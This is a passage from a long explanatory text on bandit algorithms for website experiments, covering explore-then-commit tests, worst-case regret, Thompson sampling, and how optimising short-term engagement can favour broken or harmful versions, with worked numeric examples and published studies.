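Logarithmic growth also takes time to appear. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, showed that regret passes through three phases. It first grows almost in proportion to traffic, because no reasonable rule can yet distinguish the arms. Differences between the arms then begin to show, and only in the third phase is the growth logarithmic. They warn that many applications may never reach this last phase, especially those with many arms.

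### Testing first and committing afterwards

The Lai–Robbins bound also does not cover rules that do well only on some problems. A platform that always showed B would have no regret if B were better but would lose heavily if A were. A fixed test designed for a known gap is a less extreme example. It belongs to the explore-first, or explore-then-commit, family. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) lists clinical trials, crowdsourcing and marketing among the family's common uses.

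Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculated the best length for such a test when rewards are normally distributed and the gap is known. Allowing for a standard deviation of s, the number of showings per arm is:

n = (2s² / gap²) × W(T² gap⁴ / (32π s⁴))

W(y) is the number w for which w × e^w = y. For the two buttons and a million visitors, n is about 8,700. The platform loses 87 sign-ups during the test and an average of 19 afterwards, because A wins about one test in 530. The total of 106 is below the Lai–Robbins figure of 147 because the plan's designer already knew the gap.

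The same plan does badly when the gap is different. This table shows the approximate number of sign-ups lost over a million visitors, with the figures for UCB1 and KL-UCB taken from the equal-index calculation:

| True rates | Test 8,700 each, then commit | UCB1 | KL-UCB | Lai–Robbins formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5.5% | 385 | 1,140 | 180 | 279 |
| 5% and 6% | 106 | 1,140 | 118 | 147 |
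| 5% and 10% | 435 | 450 | 39 | 41 |

With rates of 5% and 5.5%, the test picks the wrong button about 7% of the time. With 5% and 10%, it almost never picks the wrong one, but it keeps showing A long after the answer is clear. KL-UCB adjusts to all three cases without an estimate of the gap. UCB1 does worse than the badly tuned test in every row, so a bandit rule doesn't necessarily save sign-ups.

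A test can also adapt its length by stopping once one arm has a large enough lead. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore compared this approach with rules that never commit. In the long run, each method's regret is a multiple of s² ln T / gap, and the smallest possible multiples for two arms are:

| | Test of fixed length | Test that stops on a clear lead | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
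| Gap unknown | No length works for every gap | 4 | 2 |

Committing therefore doubles the long-run loss, even with the best stopping rule. When the gap is unknown, this is partly because an equal split leaves both averages uncertain. A bandit sends most visitors to B, which makes B's average almost exact, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from A. A bandit can also switch versions if the leader's later results are poor.

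Like the Lai–Robbins formula, these multiples can be misleading at realistic numbers of visitors. For the two buttons and a million visitors, the multiple of 4 implies that the fixed-length test with a known gap loses 287 sign-ups, but its expected loss is actually 106. In the 2016 simulations, the test that stopped on a clear lead did very well in short trials. The other adaptive methods beat it only when T × gap² / s² was much larger than 10, which for these buttons means far more than about 5,000 visitors.

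### Planning for the worst gap

Logarithmic guarantees depend on the gap, which the platform does not know when it plans a trial. The formula 8 ln T / gap also grows without limit as the gap shrinks, even though showing the worse of two nearly identical buttons can add very little regret. A worst-case guarantee avoids both problems by setting a single limit on regret that holds for every possible set of rates.

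For K arms and T visitors, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(KT). If the platform divides its visitors equally, each arm is shown to T/K of them, and the error in its average is about s√(K/T), where s is the standard deviation of a single visitor's outcome. An arm that is better than the others by about this much is hard to pick out, and missing it for most of the trial loses about s√(K/T) per visitor, or s√(KT) in all. This is roughly the worst case, because missing a smaller advantage loses less and a larger one is easier to detect. For two buttons and a million visitors, s√(KT) is about 320 sign-ups, which indicates the scale of the loss rather than an exact limit.

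No rule can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √(KT). Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz give a short proof of an established result that, for any rule, some set of success rates produces a regret of at least one twentieth of √(KT), provided T is at least K. The difficult cases in the proof have success rates close to 50%, where yes-or-no outcomes vary most.

A test whose length is fixed in advance has a worse guarantee. In an exercise, Slivkins asks readers to prove that its worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3), even with two arms. A hundred times as much traffic can therefore raise regret about 22-fold, compared with tenfold for a rule that achieves √(KT). UCB1 comes closer to the best rate, but Han and colleagues showed that its worst-case regret still exceeds that rate by a factor that grows like √(ln T).

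KL-UCB-switch, a rule analysed by Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues, has both kinds of guarantee. For each arm, it starts with an index much like KL-UCB's and switches to one called MOSS after (T/K)^(1/5) showings, or 13 for two buttons and a million visitors. The MOSS bonus falls to zero once the arm has had an equal share of the planned traffic, T/K showings. KL-UCB-switch matches the Lai–Robbins rate on each fixed problem, and its regret never exceeds K − 1 + 23√(KT). In the same example, that limit is about 32,500 sign-ups, more than three times the loss from showing everyone A.

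The worst-case result is therefore more useful to a practitioner for its rate of growth than for its constants. Under the √(KT) rate, testing four times as many versions doubles the worst-case loss. Four times as many visitors also doubles the total but halves the loss per visitor. A team can use these proportions to decide, before it has any results, how many versions its traffic can support.

The logarithmic guarantee is more useful once past tests or early data suggest how large the gaps are. It then shows which arms will cause large losses before they are ruled out and how little the loss should grow if the trial continues. With two buttons whose sign-up rates differ by one percentage point, extending the trial from one million visitors to a hundred million raises the Lai–Robbins figure from 147 lost sign-ups to only 197.

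With fifty buttons, one with a sign-up rate of 6% and the rest with 5%, the logarithmic guarantee is not very informative at a million visitors. The one-point gap is less than twice Han and colleagues' threshold, which rises to about 0.6 points. By the equal-index calculation, UCB1 loses about 9,600 sign-ups, compared with 9,800 if each button gets an equal share of the visitors.

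## Thompson sampling

Unlike a UCB rule, which always makes the same choice given the same data, Thompson sampling chooses at random. It shows each arm with the probability, given the data so far, that the arm is the best one. A button that is probably worse keeps getting some visitors, but fewer and fewer as the evidence against it grows.

### The algorithm for yes-or-no outcomes

The algorithm needs a posterior for each arm's true rate, and a Beta distribution is convenient for sign-ups. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1) for rates x between 0 and 1, and its mean is α/(α + β). The usual starting point, or prior, is Beta(1, 1), under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

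Updating takes one addition. If a visitor signs up, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by x, which adds one to α. If the visitor leaves, the rule multiplies it by 1 − x, which adds one to β. The platform therefore has to store only two counts per arm. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

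1. Start every arm with S = 0 successes and F = 0 failures.
2. When a visitor arrives, draw one random rate for each arm from Beta(S + 1, F + 1).
3. Show the arm with the highest draw.
4. Add one to that arm's S if the visitor signs up, and to its F otherwise.

They also extend the procedure to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the share of a video that someone watches. If a visitor watches 70% of the video, the platform tosses a coin that comes up heads 70% of the time and records heads as a success. The coin adds noise but leaves each arm's average reward unchanged.

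One draw from each posterior is enough to choose each version with the right probability. Together, the draws are one possible pair of true rates, sampled according to how plausible that pair is given the data. The probability that A's draw is higher therefore equals the posterior probability that A's true rate is higher, so the algorithm doesn't need to calculate it.

After the unlucky start, in which button A got 54 sign-ups from 900 showings and B, the better button, got four from 100, Thompson sampling shows B to about 27% of visitors. B's average can then recover while most visitors still see A, the current leader.

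### Turning probabilities into the next day's traffic

A site that updates once a day can estimate each version's probability of being best from many simulated draws, as DoorDash's platform does, and use these probabilities as the next day's traffic shares.

Suppose each button has been shown 1,000 times, with 60 sign-ups for B and 50 for A. B's posterior is Beta(61, 941) and A's is Beta(51, 951). Their means differ by one percentage point, and the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of about 1.03 points. A's draw is higher only when the difference falls at least 0.97 standard deviations or so below its mean. This happens about 16% of the time, so about 160 visitors in a batch of 1,000 see A.

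With ten times the data and the same rates, B has 600 sign-ups from 10,000 showings and A has 500. The standard deviation of the difference between their draws falls to 0.32 percentage points, so B's average lead is 3.1 standard deviations. A's draw is higher only about 0.1% of the time, which means about one of the next 1,000 visitors sees A.

Under the posteriors from the smaller data set, sending all of the next 1,000 visitors to B would lose an expected 0.9 sign-ups, because A may be the better button. Thompson sampling would lose 2.5 and an equal split 5.9. Compared with showing everyone B, Thompson sampling therefore gives up about 1.6 sign-ups that day to keep learning about A.

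An arm's share depends on how much the platform knows about its rivals as well as about the arm itself. In *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, Scott (2010) gives the example of an arm with 20 successes in 50 trials. If its rival has two successes in three trials, the first arm has an 18% chance of being better. If the rival has 20 successes in 30 trials, the same success rate, that chance drops to 0.8%.

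### Confident priors, wrong and right

A team can replace Beta(1, 1) with a prior that reflects what it expects. Beta(40, 960) has a mean of 4% and carries about as much weight as 1,000 earlier visitors. Suppose that A's long record has fixed its rate at 5%, and that B's true rate is 6% but the team expects 4%. The outcome depends on how confident the team is:

| Prior for B | Weight in visitors | Share of the first visitors who see B | Showings before B's expected rate reaches 5% |
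|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 95% | 0 |
| Beta(40, 960) | 1,000 | 6% | about 1,000 |
| Beta(400, 9,600) | 10,000 | one in a million | about 10,000 |

With the strongest prior, the platform would serve about a million visitors before showing B even once. Data soon overwhelm a prior in a fixed test, but in a bandit the prior also affects which data arrive, and B's posterior can't change while nobody sees B. For this reason, *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) warns against the common assumption that data will soon overwhelm the prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) adds that the standard guarantees assume diffuse priors, and that the greatest danger is a prior that makes the best arm look unlikely to be best.

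Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied how the prior affects regret when there are two arms and two candidate descriptions of them, one of which is true. If the prior gives the true description a small probability p, worst-case regret over T visitors is of order √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it is of order √((1 − p)T). Cutting p from 50% to 0.5% can therefore raise worst-case regret about tenfold, and raising p from 50% to 99.5% can reduce it by a similar factor.

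General guarantees are much weaker. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that a wrong prior changes the expected reward by at most 2H² × B × TV, where H is the number of visitors, B is the largest possible difference between the arms' rates, and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and right priors give to any event. Since no rule can lose more than H × B, this limit is informative for 20,000 visitors only if TV is below one in 40,000, and no team can estimate a prior that precisely.

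Past experiments can supply a useful prior. Suppose earlier buttons, tested on 1,000 visitors each, had sign-up rates that averaged 5% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about one point in the true rates. For a Beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation, α + β = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² − 1 = 474, which gives roughly Beta(24, 450). A new button then starts with about an even chance of being shown instead of one known to convert 5% of visitors, compared with a 95% chance under the flat prior.

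With this prior, Thompson sampling takes longer to move visitors away from an unusually bad new button. If a button gets two sign-ups from its first 200 visitors, the probability that its true sign-up rate is above 5% is about 0.2% under the flat prior and about 7% under Beta(24, 450). A cautious team can keep the mean but give the prior less weight, for example by using Beta(5, 95).

A wrong model can do more lasting harm than a wrong prior. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves with two arms when none of the models it considers is true. In some cases the algorithm settles into one of two states by chance, and in others it never settles. Either way, it can keep losing reward no matter how much data it collects. Beta posteriors assume fixed rates, so drift in those rates can also make them inaccurate.

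### Neglect and revival

Few people used Thompson's idea for the rest of the twentieth century, though reinforcement learning researchers rediscovered it several times. Most theorists worked instead on UCB rules and on the Gittins index, a score for each arm that gives the optimal strategy when future rewards lose value at a constant rate.

Scott, a statistician at Google, argued in 2010 that Thompson's rule suited websites better because it was simple and could handle updates in batches. In 100 simulated experiments, he compared ten versions with conversion rates between 0% and 10%, updating after about every 1,000 visitors. Splitting visitors equally lost more than ten times as many conversions as Thompson sampling. When Scott updated after each of 10,000 visitors, Thompson sampling produced fewer conversions than two forms of the Gittins index and a rule that always showed the version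 most likely to be best. But its results varied least between runs, and it most often favoured the best version at the end.

Scott also showed how the method can share information between arms. He simulated 120 page designs that combined four features, such as a font or an image. A bandit that treated the designs as unrelated lost an average of 745 conversions in 10,000 trials, while one that estimated the effect of each feature lost 166. The gain might be smaller on a real page, because the simulated features had separate, additive effects that matched the second bandit's model. Sharing information in this way addresses one of DoorDash's complaints, that results from one setting did not help to estimate another.

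*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) brought the method to a wider audience. Chapelle and Li, who worked at Yahoo, thought the method might be unpopular because it lacked theoretical guarantees. In simulations with 10 or 100 arms, Thompson sampling had lower regret than a UCB rule whose bonus was tighter than UCB1's, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate.

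They then tested Thompson sampling on advertising, using real page visits and advertisements but simulated clicks. The system updated hourly and chose from an average of 1,364 eligible advertisements. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.8% in click rate, compared with 4.1% for the best UCB setting, 5.0% for the greedy rule and 32% for random choice. The greedy rule did well for a rule that never explores on purpose, probably because the changing mix of users and pages made it try different advertisements.

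Halving the width of the posteriors, which reduces exploration, lowered regret slightly, from 3.8% to 3.7%. In a separate simulation, narrower posteriors also lowered average regret over moderate periods, but a few runs had very high regret.

Chapelle and Li tested the methods on news articles using 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page from June 2009, in which Yahoo had shown each person a randomly chosen article. UCB did well when results arrived every ten minutes but got much worse as the delay grew. With hourly updates, Thompson sampling got clearly more clicks than the other methods.

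A further simulation isolated the effect of delay. It had ten items whose click rates varied widely, and at each step there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new item would replace one of them. These are the clicks lost over a million steps:

| Steps between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | UCB's loss as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 3.0 |
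| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.8 |

Thompson sampling is more robust to delay, but its loss still rises more than sixfold when it updates only every 1,000 steps. Items last 10,000 steps on average, so the algorithm goes without new feedback for a tenth of a typical item's life.

### The regret proofs of 2011 to 2013

Agrawal and Goyal first proved that Thompson sampling's regret grows only with the logarithm of traffic, T. For two arms, their upper bound on regret is of order ln T / gap + 1 / gap³. With a gap of one percentage point, 1 / gap³ is a million, so the bound gives no useful estimate of the regret itself.

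The standard argument for UCB does not carry over to Thompson sampling. It relies on the best arm's UCB index almost always lying above that arm's true rate, so that the platform soon stops choosing a worse arm it has tested well. A Thompson draw for the best arm falls below the true rate about half the time. If the best arm has had few showings and an unlucky start, the platform can keep showing a worse arm to a large share of visitors, even when it knows the worse arm's rate precisely.

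Agrawal and Goyal therefore counted the visitors who arrive between one showing of the best arm and the next. The best arm's posterior doesn't change during that interval, so the algorithm makes an independent draw from the same distribution for each new visitor. If each draw wins with probability q, the expected wait is 1/q − 1 visitors. After B's unlucky start, q is 27% and the expected wait is less than three visitors. Most of the difficulty in the proof is showing that very small values of q are rare enough to keep the total wait short.

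Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in *Thompson Sampling* (2012) that the method matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound for yes-or-no rewards. Agrawal and Goyal gave another proof in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) and added a worst-case upper bound on regret of order √(KT ln T) for K arms, the same rate as the best known bound for UCB1.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared the rules in simulation. In two problems with two arms each and 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling always had lower average regret than KL-UCB. In the ten-arm case that Garivier and Cappé had used for KL-UCB, Thompson sampling had the lowest average regret of the methods they tried over 20,000 rounds. It was also the easiest of the optimal rules to implement, since it needs one random draw per arm, while KL-UCB requires solving an equation for each arm.

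### Why random draws balance exploring and earning

The proofs show that the method works without making clear what it optimises. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, found an answer for two arms. For each visitor, Thompson sampling picks the odds that minimise:

(M − x)² + u × x

M is the expected rate of whichever arm is truly better, x is the expected reward from the next visitor, and u measures the remaining uncertainty. The squared term alone would send every visitor to the leading arm. The other term penalises that choice, and the penalty shrinks as u does.

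The uncertainty u is a variance multiplied by an average expected loss. The variance is that of a variable that equals +1 if A is better and −1 if B is, and it is largest when the two are equally likely to be better. The loss is the average of the expected losses from choosing B when A is better and from choosing A when B is better. Exploration therefore continues while the winner is unclear and the expected loss from a wrong choice is large.

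Minimising the formula gives x = M − u/2, so the expected loss per visitor is u/2. If two versions get 60 and 50 sign-ups from 1,000 showings each, u is about 0.0051, so the expected loss is about 2.5 sign-ups per 1,000 visitors. With ten times the data, it falls to about 0.01 sign-ups per 1,000 visitors.

Thompson sampling has a weakness when all the uncertainty is about the leading arm. It still shows some visitors the other arm, from which the platform learns almost nothing. Suppose an old button has converted 5% of a million visitors, and a new one has six sign-ups from its first 100. The new button looks better and is also the one the platform needs to learn about, but Thompson sampling still shows the old button to about 24% of visitors.

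Qu and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a policy that plans ahead to minimise the sum of squared expected losses. After 20 rounds with two yes-or-no arms, the planning policy had about 30% less regret. Applying a single step of the same planning method to Thompson sampling closed about 90% of the gap. This suggests a possible improvement to Thompson sampling more than a replacement for it, because website trials are usually much longer than 20 rounds and the planning method needs far more computation. Qu and colleagues also proved that turning exploration up or down by multiplying u by any constant other than 1 can make the rule commit permanently to an arm that may be worse.

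### Thompson sampling or UCB on a live platform

If results arrive before the next visitor, the choice between Thompson sampling and KL-UCB matters little, because both have the same long-run guarantee. It matters more when a platform updates in batches. A plain UCB rule has no new data between updates, so it shows everyone the same arm. With ten untested buttons and daily updates, it takes ten days to try them all, while Thompson sampling gives each about a tenth of the first day's traffic. Scott points out that trying one arm per day has the same expected loss as an equal split but a larger variance, because all of a day's traffic goes to one arm.

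A team can reduce the problem by counting showings before their results arrive. Each showing then shrinks that arm's bonus during the day, so the algorithm also chooses other arms. Thompson sampling spreads the traffic without this adjustment.

Random choice also makes the log more useful. With daily shares, the platform can record that each visitor had a 16% chance of seeing A and an 84% chance of seeing B. An analyst can later weight each result by one over its probability, so each person who saw A counts for about six. A plain UCB rule gives the chosen arm a probability of 1 and the others 0, so no weighting can recover how that day's visitors would have responded to the other arms.

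The recorded probabilities have to be accurate, especially small ones. An arm with a 0.1% chance of being best comes out best in about ten of 10,000 simulated draws, give or take three. With only 1,000 draws, there is about a 37% chance that it never comes out best, and the platform would then give it no traffic the next day. A team can prevent this by using more draws or by setting a minimum share of traffic for each arm. If the platform instead makes a fresh draw for every visitor, it doesn't need the probabilities to run the algorithm, so it has to calculate them separately for the log.

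The rules also behave differently when two arms are nearly equal. Suppose both buttons convert exactly 5% of visitors. After 1,000 showings each, A's posterior probability of being better is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the next day's split has a one-in-five chance of being 90/10 or more uneven. The chance is almost the same if the rates are 5% and 5.1%. The split can keep drifting as more data arrive and never settle.

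A UCB rule pulls identical arms back towards equal shares of traffic, because the arm shown less often has the larger bonus. Thompson sampling can leave the split uneven. This loses no sign-ups when the arms are equal, but it can matter to anyone whose income depends on the traffic. It also leaves less data on one arm. That is a reason to use top-two variants, which give the runner-up more traffic, when the aim is to name a winner.

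## What goes wrong when the outcome is short-term engagement

Thompson sampling and UCB rules find the arm with the highest average reward, however the team defines reward. Platforms usually choose engagement, such as clicks, searches or minutes of viewing, because they can record it quickly. If the arm with the most clicks is the wrong one to show, a better allocation rule only moves users to it sooner.

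A bandit that optimises short-term engagement can choose the wrong arm. A fault in the product can make people click more. An arm can also change how people respond to everything they see later, and a bandit that counts only the next click misses this effect. People also click on things that, on reflection, they would rather see less often. These problems arise mostly with features that people use repeatedly, such as search results, notifications and feeds.

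### Bing's ranking bug

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who had not found what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which looked useful by comparison. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success.

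A bandit using either figure as its reward would have sent more and more users to the broken version. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gain to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. If the bug had not yet changed how often people visited, total queries would have stayed above their old level until visits fell by about 9%, and revenue until visits fell by about 23%. A bandit that updates daily would have moved most of the traffic to the broken version long before then.

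To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot show which version is better. Queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, are ambiguous because a rise can mean that people are struggling and a fall can mean that they have given up. Sessions per user are more informative, since satisfied people come back. Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

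Recorded clicks can also rise when a page gets slower. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code ran whenever someone clicked on a search result, which slightly delayed the next page, yet recorded clicks went up. A browser has to report each click to the server, and some reports are lost if the next page opens too soon. The delay gave more reports time to arrive. A bandit comparing a fast version with a slow one could favour the slow one because it loses fewer reports.

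### Advertisements that teach people to look away

At Bing, the measure was wrong from the first day. A measure can also reflect users' current behaviour accurately but fail to predict how that behaviour will change. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become more willing to look. Google's advertising staff call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness.

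An ordinary A/B test measures users' learned response together with the immediate effect of the new design. The immediate effect is usually larger, and it varies with the season and other changes to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate them. One is to show two groups of users different versions for several months, then show both the same version. Any remaining difference comes from what people learned earlier.

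The other way gives results while the trial is still running. Google shows version B to a fixed group throughout the trial, and to a second group drawn anew each day from people who otherwise see version A. Both groups see B on any given day, but only the fixed group is used to it, so the difference between their click rates measures the learning so far. In ten such studies of changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. A typical study lasted about three months.

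A bandit that chooses a version separately for each visit cannot measure this learning. Everyone sees a mixture of versions, so the habits that one version creates affect the results of all of them. Suppose a page with more advertisements immediately gets 20% more ad clicks, but after some months makes people 30% less likely to click on any advertisement. If everyone sees the crowded page, clicks end up at 1.2 × 0.7 = 84% of their original level. When the bandit tries the old page again on the same people, it gets only 70%. The crowded page still looks 20% better, although returning to the old page permanently would eventually restore clicks to 100%.

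According to the abstract of Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), people become more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked on. The measures of quality were the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. In 2011, Google changed its auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures, but Google earns its money from advertising, so it had a strong reason to check the result before removing half of those ads.

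### Notifications that drive people away

People can also leave altogether. Suppose a platform is choosing between two notifications. 5% of recipients click on A and 0.1% respond to it by turning notifications off. For B, the figures are 6% and 0.5%. A bandit with clicks as its reward picks B, despite the higher opt-out rate.

If each send carries the same chance of an opt-out, a person receives on average one divided by that chance before leaving, which is 1,000 sends of A or 200 of B. Therefore:

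expected clicks before opt-out = click rate / opt-out rate

This gives 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 clicks for A and 0.06 / 0.005 = 12 for B. The advantage of A takes a long time to appear:

| Sends planned per person | Clicks per person, A | Clicks per person, B | Still subscribed, A | Still subscribed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 97% | 86% |
| 96 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 91% | 62% |
| 365 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 69% | 16% |
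| No limit | 50 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

With one notification a day, B stays ahead in total clicks for about three months. A bandit that tracks clicks per send would not detect the problem even after a year. People who opt out get no more notifications, so they drop out of the average and B's click rate stays at 6%.

A subscriber who always gets A will click 50 more times on average. If the platform sends B once and then returns to A, the expected total is 0.06 + 0.995 × 50 = 49.81. The bandit records a gain of 0.01 clicks, but the platform loses 0.19 expected clicks overall. B is better only if a subscriber who stays is expected to click fewer than 2.5 more times, for example near the end of a short campaign.

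Although opt-outs are rare, the difference in opt-out rates is easier to detect than the difference in click rates. By the standard formula for a fixed test, a team needs about 2,900 sends of each notification to distinguish opt-out rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, compared with about 8,150 to distinguish the click rates. The bandit goes wrong because its reward doesn't include opt-outs.

The example makes B look somewhat worse than it would be in practice. The people most annoyed by notifications will tend to leave first, so the opt-out rate among the rest should fall, and B should get more than 12 clicks per person. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues at Twitter address the concern that people who get too many notifications may disable them. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm can count later rewards as well as the next one, to decide when to send a notification.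 In an experiment on the live service, this method improved user retention.

### Reminders that wear off

People who stay subscribed can still tire of a message. Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends daily reminders to practise and used to pick them at random from a pool. It then introduced a bandit to choose them, which Yancey and Settles described in a 2020 paper. The bandit's reward is a completed lesson, which is closer to the app's purpose than a click.

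The team began with about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Some reminders go only to people who are likely to practise anyway, such as those with long streaks of daily lessons, and simple averages would have favoured those reminders. So the team compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. The team also confirmed from the data that a reminder works best when it is new to the person, and that the effect wears off.

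A standard bandit works badly when repetition makes a reminder less effective, because it keeps repeating the best arm. Duolingo added a penalty for reminders that a learner has seen recently. The penalty fades along the same forgetting curve that the app uses to decide when to repeat a word. Within weeks, more learners were completing lessons more often, and tens of thousands of new learners had returned.

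Resting reminders between uses can matter more than picking the best one. Suppose reminder X gets 6% of people to practise when it is fresh, and Y and Z each get 5%. Sending a reminder drops its rate to three percentage points below its fresh level, and that gap halves each day. Sending X every day then gets 4.5% of people to practise. Alternating X and Y gets an average of 4.75%, and rotating all three gets 4.96%, even though Y and Z are weaker.

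Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards*, study a general version of this problem. The platform can use a limited number of arms in each period, and an arm's expected reward drops at once after use and recovers with rest. They propose an algorithm that learns a schedule instead of a single best arm. It has performance guarantees and doesn't assume a particular shape for the recovery. Neither this model nor Duolingo's penalty deals with people who turn notifications off, because resting a reminder cannot bring them back.

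### When people keep scrolling but would rather stop

Users who leave or stop responding eventually show up in the data if the platform keeps counting them. It is harder to detect a user who stays, scrolls for an hour and regrets it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen even when the platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

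Their model divides a person into two decision-makers. An impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective self decides when the impulse is absent, and also decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
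- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self remains interested.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulse then adds another p/(1 − p). Those extra items bring no value and still take up time. The two totals are:

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

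net benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
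| Slightly beyond that | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

Two of the changes produce sessions of 14 items, but one raises the person's benefit from 5 to 7 and the other lowers it to 1. A platform cannot tell them apart by session length alone. When a platform increases only p, engagement peaks at the point where the person gets no benefit from visiting, and a slightly higher p makes them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. If a bandit averages session length only over people who visit, the average also leaves out those who quit.

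Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 times p in this example, the benefit grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, so longer sessions indicate greater benefit over that range. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 items per session.

The model is a thought experiment whose arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't estimate p for any real platform. It also assumes that people can predict how much a visit will benefit them. Someone who overestimates the benefit would keep coming back and end up worse off, and the platform would get no warning.

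### What Twitter's algorithm showed its users

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether what users engage with on Twitter (now X) differs from what they prefer on reflection. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Its ranking was personalised, unlike a bandit choosing between a few designs, but it had the same kind of target, short-term engagement.

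In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each person followed. This second list accounts for the possibility that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations:

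| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.06 would mean that the algorithm's tweet was rated higher than a recent one in about 52% of random pairings. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological list. Time spent therefore clearly favoured the algorithm, while ratings favoured it only slightly overall and went against it on politics.

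Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person, from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but most of the improvement came from leaving out tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the list was much less hostile and didn't show readers more tweets from their own side.

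The study measured reactions to single tweets over about two weeks. It does not show that the algorithm changed anyone's lasting opinions. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The two lists are also not fully independent, because the algorithm has influenced whom people follow over the years.

### Why a longer horizon can create a new problem

An algorithm that counted a person's clicks over a whole year would avoid notification B, but it would also be rewarded for changing the person. Suppose 4% of readers click on a sensational headline and 5% on a plain one, but each sensational headline makes a reader 0.1 percentage points more likely to click on each of the next 30 headlines. On average, showing the sensational headline loses 0.01 clicks now and gains 0.03 later.

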